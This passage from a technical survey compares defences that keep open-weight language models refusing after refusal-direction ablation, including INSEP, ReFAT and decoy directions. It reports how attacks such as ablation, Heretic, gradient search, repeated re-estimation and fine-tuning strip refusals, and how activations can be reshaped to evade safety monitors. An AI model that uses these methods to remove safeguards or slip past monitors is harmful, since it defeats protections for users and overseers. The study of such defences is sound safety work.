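| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

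AMRA ranked second on harm but last on the composite. INSEP had the highest composite on all eight models when harm was averaged over the attacks, although on Mistral 7B it led ART by only 0.629 to 0.614. INSEP protected Mistral least, with harm between 0.23 and 0.37 under every attack. Every defence other than INSEP scored below the undefended model on at least two of the eight models.

INSEP's side effects were mostly modest. The clearest was a rise in over-refusal on Phi-4, from 10% to 22%. MMLU scores fell by about four percentage points on the three largest models.

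The results for Qwen2.5-7B show how differently one defence can perform against different attacks. The first five columns of figures are harm scores.

| Defence | Ablation | Affine editing | Several directions | Heretic | Prefilling | Over-refusal | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 6% | 0.864 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 6% | 0.607 |
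| Booster | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 5% | 0.551 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 8% | 0.517 |
| None | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 5% | 0.471 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 5% | 0.459 |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 33% | 0.416 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 4% | 0.291 |

Latent adversarial training almost eliminated harm from prefilling but did not protect against Heretic. ReFAT made the model more vulnerable to three of the attacks and made prefilling about five times as harmful.

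On the undefended Qwen model, the attack that removes several directions caused far less harm than removing one. Piras and colleagues, who developed the attack, consistently found the opposite, so its settings may not have suited this model. Low harm from this attack is therefore weaker evidence that a defence works on Qwen than low harm from ordinary ablation. Across all eight models, it was still the most effective attack against INSEP, with an average harm of 0.113. Heretic averaged 0.820 against the undefended models and 0.081 against INSEP. Brugere and colleagues attribute this drop to Heretic's reliance on the difference in means, which INSEP makes uninformative.

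### Results against the best attack

An attacker needs only one working attack to remove a model's refusals. Replacing average harm with the highest harm from any attack lowered INSEP's composite score by 7%, compared with an average drop of 36% across the comparison. INSEP ranked first on seven models, but on Mistral it scored 0.559 and representation rerouting scored 0.581, even though only 62% of the rerouted model's replies were coherent. These figures average each attack's harm over repeated runs before taking the highest, so an attacker who kept the best single run could do better.

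The attacks in the main comparison also omit the original attack's search over token positions. This could favour INSEP, which reduces separability only at the last token of the prompt. When Brugere and colleagues let three of the attacks search the last five positions on Llama 3.2 1B, worst-case harm against INSEP rose from 0.146 in the standard tests to 0.328. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered it to 0.133 with no loss in the composite, but took 500 steps instead of 150.

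### How fair the comparison is

Brugere and colleagues designed both INSEP and the benchmark on which it came first. Two of their other tests support the ranking. When they recalculated the averages without prefilling, the only attack that does not edit the weights, INSEP still led ART by 0.789 to 0.540. They also searched for better settings for five of the defences on Qwen2.5-7B, making 100 attempts for each. The best composite scores were 0.949 for INSEP, 0.763 for representation rerouting, 0.743 for AMRA, 0.730 for ART and 0.398 for ReFAT.

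Tuning helped the competitors considerably. Tuned representation rerouting had the second-best result, with almost no harm under four attacks. But its harm was 0.824 under ordinary ablation, and its composite would be only about 0.16 if measured against the worst attack.

Implementation details may matter more than these scores suggest. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested two defences against harmful fine-tuning and found that a new random seed, different training code or a small change to the prompt template could make an apparently durable defence fail. ReFAT, ART and AMRA have no public code, so Brugere and colleagues wrote their own versions. They judged ART's published learning rate too low for the adapter they were training but raised it on only two of the eight models, so ART may have been undertrained on the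 other six.

The prompts the attacks used to estimate refusal directions also largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. An attacker using prompts outside that data might find a difference that training had not removed. Brugere and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B by estimating the direction from a separate set of prompts. The AUC rose to 0.65, but harm after ablation was only 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one small model and one attack.

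### Attacks and defences outside the comparison

All the weight-editing attacks computed their directions on the defended model, so INSEP's resistance does not depend on attackers using outdated directions. But no attack used gradient descent on that model to find a direction whose removal stops it from refusing, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with ordinary models. Heretic's search adjusts how and where it removes directions, but still builds them from the difference in means. INSEP makes the difference in means uninformative, so the lack of a gradient-based test is an important gap. Fail-closed Llama 3, for example, withstood the removal of the difference in means but was weaker against a direction found by gradient search.

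Harmful fine-tuning also still works against INSEP. In a small test outside the main comparison, 100 steps of it raised harm on Llama 3.2 1B to 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it.

The comparison does not include extended refusals, varied openings, fail-closed alignment or decoy directions. Muhamed and colleagues released their decoy method after Brugere and colleagues had run the evaluation. Results from separate studies cannot be compared directly, because a harm score of 0.08 averaged over five attacks measures something different from an attack success rate of 1.8% under ablation. The comparison therefore shows INSEP ahead of six defences, only three of which (ReFAT, ART and AMRA) specifically target the refusal direction.

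## How to measure whether refusal has been spread

INSEP nearly eliminated the separation between harmful and benign prompts along the difference-in-means direction, but another direction still separated them almost perfectly. Someone who measured only one of these directions would conclude either that the signal had gone or that nothing had changed, depending on which they chose. Studies of these defences use at least six measures, and a model can score well on one and badly on another.

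| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between class averages | How far the average harmful activation is from the average benign one | It can be large when the whole signal lies along one direction |
| Stable rank of refusal residuals | How evenly harmful prompts' displacement from the benign average is divided among directions | It rises when the prompts cover more topics, even if refusal doesn't depend on topic |
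| Overlap of subspaces | How closely two sets of directions coincide, such as an attacker's estimate and the directions that cause refusal | Removing a direction with a small overlap can still delete the whole signal, and a large overlap may reflect the choice of prompts |
| Cone dimension | The size of a region in which every direction controls refusal on its own | It counts ways to break refusal, which are the opposite of backups |
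| Separability | The gap between harmful and benign prompts along one direction, relative to their spread | It can fall to zero while another direction still separates the prompts |
| Refusal after removing *k* directions | How often the model still refuses | It depends on which directions the researcher removes, and damaged replies can pass for safe ones |

### How varied topics raise stable rank

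Stable rank is easy to misread because it depends on the prompts as well as the model. Suppose a toy model has five coordinates and refuses when the first exceeds 3, while the other four only record the topic. Each harmful prompt gives 6 on the first coordinate and 12 on the coordinate for its topic. Benign prompts give zero on all five.

If all the harmful prompts share a topic, their residuals are identical and the stable rank is 1. If they cover four topics equally, the squared singular values are in the ratio 72 : 36 : 36 : 36, so the stable rank is $180/72 = 2.5$. The model is the same in both cases and still has one route to refusal. With four topics, the difference in means is $(6, 3, 3, 3, 3)$, and removing that direction changes the residual of a prompt on the first topic from $(6, 12, 0, 0, 0)$ to $(0, 9, -3, -3, -3)$. The refusal coordinate is zero, so the model answers, and the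 same happens for the other three topics.

Labunets similarly raised the stable rank of a real model by changing the prompts but not the weights. Ablation also became somewhat less effective on the more varied prompts, so topic may not be the whole explanation, but neither stable rank nor the distance between averages could have been used to tell. Both measures were about the same in all the OLMo versions that had undergone refusal training, even though ablation removed far fewer refusals from the earliest one.

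### Iterative nullspace projection

Researchers in another field, linear concept erasure, had already faced the question of how many directions to remove. They try to edit a set of vectors so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen label from them. A linear classifier predicts the label from a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, $w \cdot h + b$.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out* and used it to remove gender information from word vectors. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the label, removes the classifier's direction $w$ from every vector, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It repeats this until no classifier does better than guessing the most common label. The nullspace in the name is the set of vectors $h$ for which the classifier's weighted sum, $w \cdot h$, is zero.

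"Null It Out" tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on 7,500 words with male associations, 7,500 with female associations and 7,500 neutral ones. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the male and female words apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network could still recover gender 85.0% of the time, so INLP had hidden gender only from linear classifiers.

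The 35 rounds look like a count of the directions that carry gender, and Ravfogel and colleagues did conclude that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions span it. But they had labelled the words by their position along a single direction, the one from "she" to "he". INLP needs many rounds partly because a classifier's direction usually differs from the difference in means, $\rho$. If $w$ has length 1, removing it leaves a difference of

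$$\rho - (\rho \cdot w)\,w$$

After $w$ is projected out, the difference between the averages is zero only if $w$ and $\rho$ lie along the same line. If $\rho = (3, 4)$ and the classifier has learned $w = (1, 0)$, the averages still differ by $(0, 4)$, and the next classifier can use that difference.

Removing $\rho$ itself avoids the problem. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and disturbed other relationships between words less. INLP still did better on one test of bias. The number of rounds therefore depends heavily on the method, which is a reason to be cautious about any count of refusal directions made by finding and removing them one by one.

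### LEACE and equal averages

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that explains why a single projection can be enough. No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than a constant one, which ignores its input, if and only if every class has the same average vector. This holds for any loss that is convex in the predictor's output, such as cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers.

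Equal averages are sufficient because of how linear scores average. The average of a linear score $w \cdot h + b$ over a class is $w \cdot \mu + b$, where $\mu$ is the class's average vector. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss is at least the loss at the average score, so replacing each score with its class average can't increase the expected loss. If the classes have equal averages, this replacement gives every vector the same score, so a constant predictor does at least as well as the linear one.

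Equal averages are also necessary. With two classes, harmful and benign, the best constant prediction is the share of prompts that are harmful, $p$. At that point the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights $w$ is

$$-p(1-p)(\mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}) = -p(1-p)\,\rho$$

Unless $\rho$ is zero, a small step along $\rho$ reduces the loss, so some linear classifier has a lower loss than the constant classifier. The difference in means is the first direction such a classifier would learn.

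Removing one direction at a given layer is therefore enough to defeat every linear classifier for a two-class label in this sense, no matter how many directions the harmful prompts occupy. A label with $c$ classes requires removing at most $c - 1$ directions. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model, their method removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still do better than guessing.

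LEACE is the edit that achieves this with the smallest average squared change to the vectors. For two classes, if $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations (and has an inverse), it simplifies to

$$h' = h - \frac{\rho^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\rho^\top \Sigma^{-1}\rho}\,\rho$$

Like ordinary ablation, it moves each activation only along $\rho$, but by a different distance because it accounts for correlations between coordinates. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the formula reduces to ordinary ablation when the activations have average zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Real activations don't meet those conditions, but both edits make the two averages equal.

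The theorem does not rule out refusal based on a threshold, because a threshold rule does not minimise a convex loss. Suppose all benign prompts score 0, while 90% of harmful prompts score 1 and 10% score −9. Both groups average 0, yet a model that refused whenever the score exceeded 0.5 would refuse 90% of harmful prompts and no benign ones. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also notes that a linear score can remain informative under AUC, which measures ranking, even when the averages are equal. The AUC in this example is 0.9.

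### What refusal needs to survive a removal

In case B of the three-dimensional example, which had three kinds of harmful prompt, removing the difference in means left activations of $(4, -2, -2)$, $(-2, 4, -2)$ and $(-2, -2, 4)$. Their average is $(0, 0, 0)$, the same as the benign average, so the condition in the theorem holds. The first coordinate, for instance, averages $(4 - 2 - 2)/3 = 0$ over the harmful prompts, and every other weighted sum of the coordinates also averages zero. The model still refuses all three kinds because it uses a nonlinear rule, refusing if any coordinate passes a threshold.

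To keep refusing after the removal, the model needs both variety among the harmful prompts' activations and a nonlinear rule. In case A the model used the same rule, but every harmful prompt had the same activation, so the removal moved them all onto the benign average, where no rule could detect them. If the model in case B instead refused when the sum of the coordinates exceeded 3, the removal would lower every harmful prompt's sum from 6 to 0, and the model would refuse none of them.

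Refusal can also survive if a later layer recomputes the signal from information the edit did not change, perhaps at another token position. The averages then differ again at that layer, even though the edit made them equal at the layer where it was applied.

A defence can withstand an accurate removal only if the refusal signal varies across prompts, or if later layers read it nonlinearly or recompute it. Writing the signal along more directions is not enough if later layers just add the parts together, because one removal makes the sum the same for harmful and harmless prompts. This fits Muhamed and colleagues' finding that linear rearrangements of the refusal signal failed once the attacker re-estimated the direction. Every transformer has nonlinear steps, but most ordinary models still stop refusing after one removal. Either too little useful variation remains in their activations, or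 their later layers haven't learned to use it.

A high refusal rate on a mixture of topics also doesn't show that refusals on each topic would survive a removal aimed at that topic. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a label hidden across a whole dataset can still be readable within part of it. For example, gender might be unreadable across all professions but readable among nurses. In case B, the first kind of prompt still averages $(4, -2, -2)$ after the removal, so a linear classifier can easily distinguish it from benign prompts.

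### Plotting refusal against directions removed

The most direct measure of whether refusal survives is the model's behaviour. A researcher removes one direction, then two, then more, and at each step plots how often the model refuses harmful prompts and how well it performs ordinary tasks. The refusal rate drops immediately if refusal depends on one direction, but if the model has backups, the rate stays high until the last backup is removed.

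The choice of which directions to remove can change the curve completely. The table shows the share of harmful prompts refused in the two toy cases, first when a researcher removes the coordinate axes in turn, then when they start with the difference in means.

| Toy model and directions removed | None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, axes in turn | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Case A, difference in means first | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
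| Case B, axes in turn | 100% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Case B, difference in means first | 100% | 100% | at most 33% | 0% |

Case A appears to have two backups if the researcher removes the axes, but none if they remove the difference in means first. A refusal rate that stays high shows only that removing the chosen directions failed to suppress refusal. The fair result for each number of directions is the lowest refusal rate that any method of choosing them achieves. The directions need to be estimated on the model under test, because those from an earlier version may no longer carry its refusal signal.

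The prompts used to measure refusal should also differ from those used to find the directions. The residuals of 60 prompts span at most 60 dimensions. Removing those 60 would erase everything that distinguishes these prompts from the benign average, but in a model with 2,048 dimensions, new prompts could keep part of their signal in the other 1,988. Testing on the original prompts could therefore make the model look easier to attack than it is.

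Removing random directions provides a control, because nearly any edit to a network does some damage. Belrose and colleagues used one when they removed part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. They fitted the edit for each layer after applying the edits to earlier layers, since those edits change what later layers receive. They then measured how well each model predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. For LLaMA 7B:

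| Edit | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| Random subspace of the same size | 0.69 |
| LEACE | 1.73 |
| SAL, a similar method that ignores correlations between features | 3.24 |

The random edit had no visible effect, so the damage from LEACE came from the particular directions it removed. But SAL raised the figure about two and a half times as much as LEACE did, and left the model worse than a baseline that predicts tokens only from their frequency (2.90). Belrose and colleagues conclude that they would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech if they had used only SAL. A refusal curve could mislead in the same way if the removal also deleted features the model needs to understand the request.

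Removing random directions is a weak control because it changes the activations very little. Removing 16 random directions from a 2,048-dimensional space deletes on average $16/2048$, or 0.8%, of an activation's squared length, whereas removing estimated refusal directions may delete much more. A stricter control would remove unrelated directions along which the activations vary as much as they do along the estimated refusal directions.

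A model broken by an attack can look safe if its ability isn't measured too. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, the automated tool Heretic succeeded on 0% of prompts against Triplet, a defence that reshapes activations during training, but they flagged this result because Heretic's edit had degraded the model's replies. They define a capability-constrained attack success rate, which is the highest success rate among attacks that keep ability above a chosen threshold. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10%, 40% and 70% of prompts after removing 1, 4 and 16 directions, but removing 16 pushes ability below the threshold. The constrained rate is then 40%. Because this rate depends on the threshold, it is more informative to plot both attack success and ability against the number of directions removed.

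### Which studies supply parts of the curve

Four of the studies of refusal defences each supply part of this measurement:

| Study | Directions removed together | Where the directions came from | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalson and Hong | 1 to 10 | Successive versions of the model during training | New directions from the finished model |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 1 to 32 | The defended model | Ability at each number of directions |
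| Brugere and colleagues | One, or a set of several | The defended model | Results for each number of directions |
| Labunets | 1 | The model under test | Larger numbers of directions, and new test prompts |

Coalson and Hong's experiment comes closest to the right design. When they removed up to ten directions from fail-closed Llama 3, they used one set of prompts to find the directions and others to measure the responses, so reusing prompts doesn't explain the low rate of harmful responses. However, the model's activations barely extended along the last five directions, and removing those changed very little, so the second half of the curve would probably have been flat whether or not the model had backups. They also plot harmful responses alongside the effect of adding each direction rather than alongside general ability.

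Muhamed and colleagues report the longest curve for directions estimated on a defended model. With their standard decoys, attack success rose steadily as they removed more directions. This rise is easy to interpret because an attack succeeds only if the model gives a harmful answer. The irregular curves for decoys with varied readers are harder to interpret without an ability score at each point. They do report conversation quality alongside attack success in a separate test, where the attacker repeatedly re-estimates the direction.

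Brugere and colleagues check reply quality most broadly, and they keep the test prompts separate from the prompts the attacks use. But they compare types of attack and report each attack's strongest coherent setting. This works for ranking defences, but it can't show whether refusal fails after ablating two directions or twenty.

Winninger tested Qwen 3, an ordinary model, with one, three and five directions removed. Wollschläger and colleagues provide a comparison with random directions. These results serve as a baseline for defended models, since some ordinary models also keep refusing after one direction is removed.

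## Redundancy or concealment

A model that keeps refusing after ablation may have backup routes to refusal (causal redundancy), or it may still depend on a single direction that the attacker's estimate missed (concealment). Both can produce the same refusal rate in a test, but concealment protects the model only until someone finds a better way to estimate the direction.

### What each explanation predicts

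A developer has both the original model and the defended one, so they can compare the effects of removing two refusal directions from the defended model. One direction is computed on the original model and the other on the defended model.

| Old direction removed | New direction removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers | Model answers | The defence did little |
| Model refuses | Model answers | The signal moved |
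| Model answers | Model refuses | The signal stayed where it was, but the new estimate misses it |
| Model refuses | Model refuses | Redundancy, or a signal that moved and is also hard to estimate |

DeepRefusal fits the second row when its training removes the direction only rarely, because a new direction then worked far better than the old one. Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) should fit the third row, because it plants a false signal and leaves the original refusal mechanism in place. Muhamed and colleagues tested how far DDO misdirects the attacker in Qwen3, Mistral and Yi. In the middle of the edited layers, the attacker's new estimate of the refusal direction was almost perpendicular to the original, with a cosine similarity between −0.05 and 0.05.

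Changing the estimator helps with the last row. If the signal is only concealed, another estimator should find a single direction whose removal stops the model refusing, whereas no such direction should exist if the model has real backups. Coalson and Hong removed either the difference in means or a direction found by gradient search, and several defended models resisted only the removal of the difference in means. DeepRefusal on Gemma 2 2B gave harmful responses to none of the prompts with the difference in means removed, but to 22% with the searched direction removed. For continuous adversarial training on Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 0% and 25%. This test can reveal concealment but can't rule it out, because a better estimator may not have been invented yet.

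The effect of removing more directions is harder to interpret. Suppose two toy models both stop refusing only after an attacker has removed three directions, one after another. In the first model, each direction can trigger a refusal alone, while in the second, two of the directions are decoys and refusal depends entirely on the third. Their refusal curves are identical, but if we restore the first two directions and keep only the third removed, the first model refuses again and the second still answers. Winninger made a similar comparison on ordinary Qwen 3 models and found that attacks were much less effective when the main direction stayed in place.

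### Repeated re-estimation on Llama 3

Muhamed and colleagues tested four defences on Llama 3 8B against an attacker who estimates a direction, removes it, and estimates again on the altered model, for up to eight rounds. Each round removes all the directions found so far. The defences were DDO, ReFAT, RepBend (which reshapes activations on harmful prompts) and Circuit Breakers (another name for representation rerouting). The table shows each model's highest attack success rate in any round and its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 ordinary conversations that GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10.

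| Model | Highest attack success | Round | MT-Bench before attack | MT-Bench in that round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73% | 1 | 7.89 | 7.47 |
| RepBend | 58% | 7 | 7.69 | 6.62 |
| ReFAT | 60% | 7 | 7.37 | 3.46 |
| DDO, eight groups of decoys | 65% | 5 | 7.67 | 6.17 |
| Circuit Breakers | 75% | 3 | 7.73 | 7.11 |

All of the defences failed. DDO conceals refusal by design, which makes it a useful comparison for the others. It reached its worst result in round 5, and RepBend and ReFAT reached theirs only two rounds later, so lasting several rounds is poor evidence that a model has backup routes to refusal. Circuit Breakers failed by the third round and lost little general ability. That would fit a signal that was hard to estimate at first but not hard to remove once found, although a model with two or three real backups could give the same result.

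The exact round has limited significance because attack success varied widely even on the undefended model, falling from 73% in the first round to 34% in the fourth, then rising to 69% in the sixth. A single automated judge also scored all the replies. The highest rate is still a fair measure of risk, since an attacker can stop at whichever round works best.

### Why the quality of the text matters

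The attack succeeded against ReFAT on at most 9% of prompts in the first six rounds, but this isn't good evidence that refusal survived. The first removal cut the model's MT-Bench score from 7.37 to 2.46, and the score never rose above 4.40 afterward. A model that can barely hold an ordinary conversation will give few usable harmful answers whether or not it still refuses.

Circuit Breakers had a milder version of the same problem. Before any attack, the model answered 32% of the harmful prompts, according to this test's judge. Removing one direction reduced this to zero and lowered the MT-Bench score to 5.40. Damage to the model is a likelier explanation for the drop to zero than increased refusal, because deleting a refusal direction is unlikely to make a model refuse more. The second removal brought the MT-Bench score back up to 7.19 and attack success back to 32%.

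The capability-constrained attack success rate, which counts only attacks that leave a model above some level of ability, makes the effect clearer. Applied to these results, with the unattacked models included, it gives:

| Minimum MT-Bench score | No defence | RepBend | ReFAT | DDO | Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 58% | 60% | 65% | 75% |
| 6 | 73% | 58% | 0% | 65% | 75% |
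| 7 | 73% | 43% | 0% | 28% | 75% |

ReFAT drops from 60% to zero because only the unattacked model scores above 6. DDO looks worse than RepBend at one threshold and better at the other. In the bottom row, even a defence that only conceals refusal is a real obstacle to an attacker who wants a model that works well. But MT-Bench covers only ordinary conversations, so it can't measure how useful the harmful answers were.

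### Where the defences fall

DDO belongs at the concealment end, along with refusal aliases and the bait-and-recover method. All three change what an estimator measures but do little or nothing to give the model a second way to refuse, as Truong acknowledges for refusal aliases.

Fail-closed alignment comes closest to redundancy, because it trains the model to refuse with every previously found direction removed. Three of the four models that Coalson and Hong tested withstood the removal of a direction from either estimator. Removing the searched direction partly worked on the fourth, Llama 3, so at least part of its refusal still depended on one direction. Coalson and Hong say they can't fully explain why the method works, but they suspect nonlinear mechanisms. Such a mechanism could be a real backup or a single point of failure that linear estimators can't detect. Brugere and colleagues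 know of no attack that edits weights using a nonlinear estimate of refusal, but they expect one.

INSEP is a mixed case. It makes harmful and benign prompts overlap along the difference in means, which conceals the difference from the usual estimator, but much of its success comes from training the model to refuse, and that training may have built real backups. Refusal could still depend on a single direction that comparing averages does not reveal, as in the earlier example where harmful prompts lay at 5 and −5. A newer attack matches the spread of harmful and benign activations as well as their averages, and it removes refusal in cases where an attack on the averages alone does not. Brugere and colleagues did not include it among the five attacks they ran against INSEP.

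ReFAT and DeepRefusal are meant to make refusal sturdier, but this training can produce concealment by accident, because the loss also falls if the computed direction stops matching the one refusal uses. ReFAT's results on Llama 3 look more like concealment, since the model withstood the removal of one estimated direction but not Heretic's search over many edits. Extended refusals and varied openings can't yet be classified as redundancy or concealment, because they have been tested only against the removal of a single direction.

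### A precedent in image classification

Researchers studying image classifiers ran into the same problem years ago. Attackers fool a classifier by making tiny changes to an image, and they find those changes with the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the classifier's output. Some defences made the gradient useless, for example by rounding the pixel values, which makes it zero almost everywhere. The attacks then failed, and the classifiers looked robust, although images that would fool them still existed.

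In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner named this effect obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on it. Their attacks defeated six completely and the seventh partly. One warning sign they described was that an attack without access to the gradient did better than one with it. The equivalent for refusal is an old direction that works better than one computed on the defended model.

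There is also evidence that language models have plenty of room for concealment. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that activations can often be reshaped to look harmless to a monitor without changing the model's behaviour. However, the model wrote worse database code when its activations also had to evade detection. A defender who hides refusal relies on the same flexibility in activations as the attackers in their study, who hide harmful behaviour.

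### The possible cost to safety monitors

Some safety monitors detect harmful requests by reading a model's activations, so hiding the harmfulness signal from an attacker could also hide it from these monitors. The signal is easy to read in ordinary models. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports that linear classifiers predicted harmful intent with an AUC above 0.9 before the model had written anything, using either early or late layers.

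These monitors are worth keeping. They reuse activations that the model computes anyway, and *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found them competitive with monitors that read the text, while adding much less computation. In one test, jailbreaks succeeded 50% of the time against a version of Qwen2.5-14B that harmless fine-tuning had made vulnerable. Blocking replies whenever the monitor raised an alarm cut this to 4.2%. An attacker who has the weights can run the model without a monitor, so any loss of monitoring would affect companies that host the defended model for others.

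Of the studies of these defences, the one by Brugere and colleagues comes closest to measuring this drawback. The simplest kind of monitor, which uses the difference in means, would be useless at the layer they examined in a 1B model trained with INSEP. A retrained monitor could work well there, because the whitened direction still separated the prompts almost perfectly. Removing that direction barely affected refusal, so the defender can read a signal that is of little use to an attacker.

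This was a study of how INSEP works, not a test of a monitor. AUC is also a poor measure of performance when false alarms must be rare, which is why Bailey and colleagues measured how many harmful cases a monitor catches while flagging no more than 1% of harmless ones. A direct test would run the same monitor on a model before and after the defence, then retrain the monitor and run it again. The first comparison matters because companies may keep using an existing monitor after they change the model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that such monitors depend on the geometry of one version of a model, and that researchers had mostly tested them on the version they were built for.

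The drawback of concealing the signal probably depends on how a defence does it. DDO adds a large signal on harmful prompts, which should make those prompts easier for a retrained monitor to detect. But the decoys respond to the refusal direction, so a jailbreak that suppresses this direction would probably weaken the decoys too.

### Raising the attacker's cost

Concealment can be worthwhile even if a determined attacker can get past it. Muhamed and colleagues call DDO "a cost-raising hardening layer" and say it offers no guarantee. Brugere and colleagues describe INSEP similarly. Most people who remove refusals use public tools with the default settings, so a defence that defeats those tools could prevent many modified models from appearing.

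All eight rounds of re-estimation took 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU, and the process was fully automatic. Only one person has to do this work, because everyone else can download the result. The loss of quality is more lasting, since every copy inherits it. On undefended Llama 3, the attacker reached 73% success and the model lost about 0.4 points on MT-Bench. With DDO, the attacker reached 65% and the model lost 1.5 points.

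### Limiting what ablation exposes

Russinovich's *Fool's Gold* instead assumes that the attacker will remove refusal, and trains the model to give false answers to hazardous requests once that happens. It therefore no longer matters whether refusal has backups. The defence has a similar weakness, though, because an attacker might look for a direction that switches off the false answers.

Russinovich tried five variants of the ablation attack on Qwen3-14B, and 91% to 96% of answers still had fatal flaws. Removing directions associated with the false answers helped the attacker by at most about 9 percentage points more than removing random ones. As with INSEP, detecting a behaviour in the activations was not enough to remove it. Another attack used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying. It removed the refusals, but more than half of the answers still had fatal flaws because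 the reward didn't depend on whether the answers were correct.

An attacker who compared 64 answers to the same request recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of prompts on Qwen3-14B. The rate was higher on Gemma 4 31B (25%) and Qwen3.5-27B (62.5%), each tested on 24 prompts. When the attacker could also check every critical detail, the rate on Qwen3-14B rose to 41.7%. The defence offers little protection against someone who can get the correct information elsewhere, and by design it does nothing against jailbreak prompts, which leave the weights unchanged.

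Unlike refusals, false answers may also be dangerous to act on. The judge counted an answer as fatally flawed if the procedure would fail as written, which doesn't mean that attempting it would be safe. Russinovich says safe deployment would need closer control over the content of the false answers than the study achieved.
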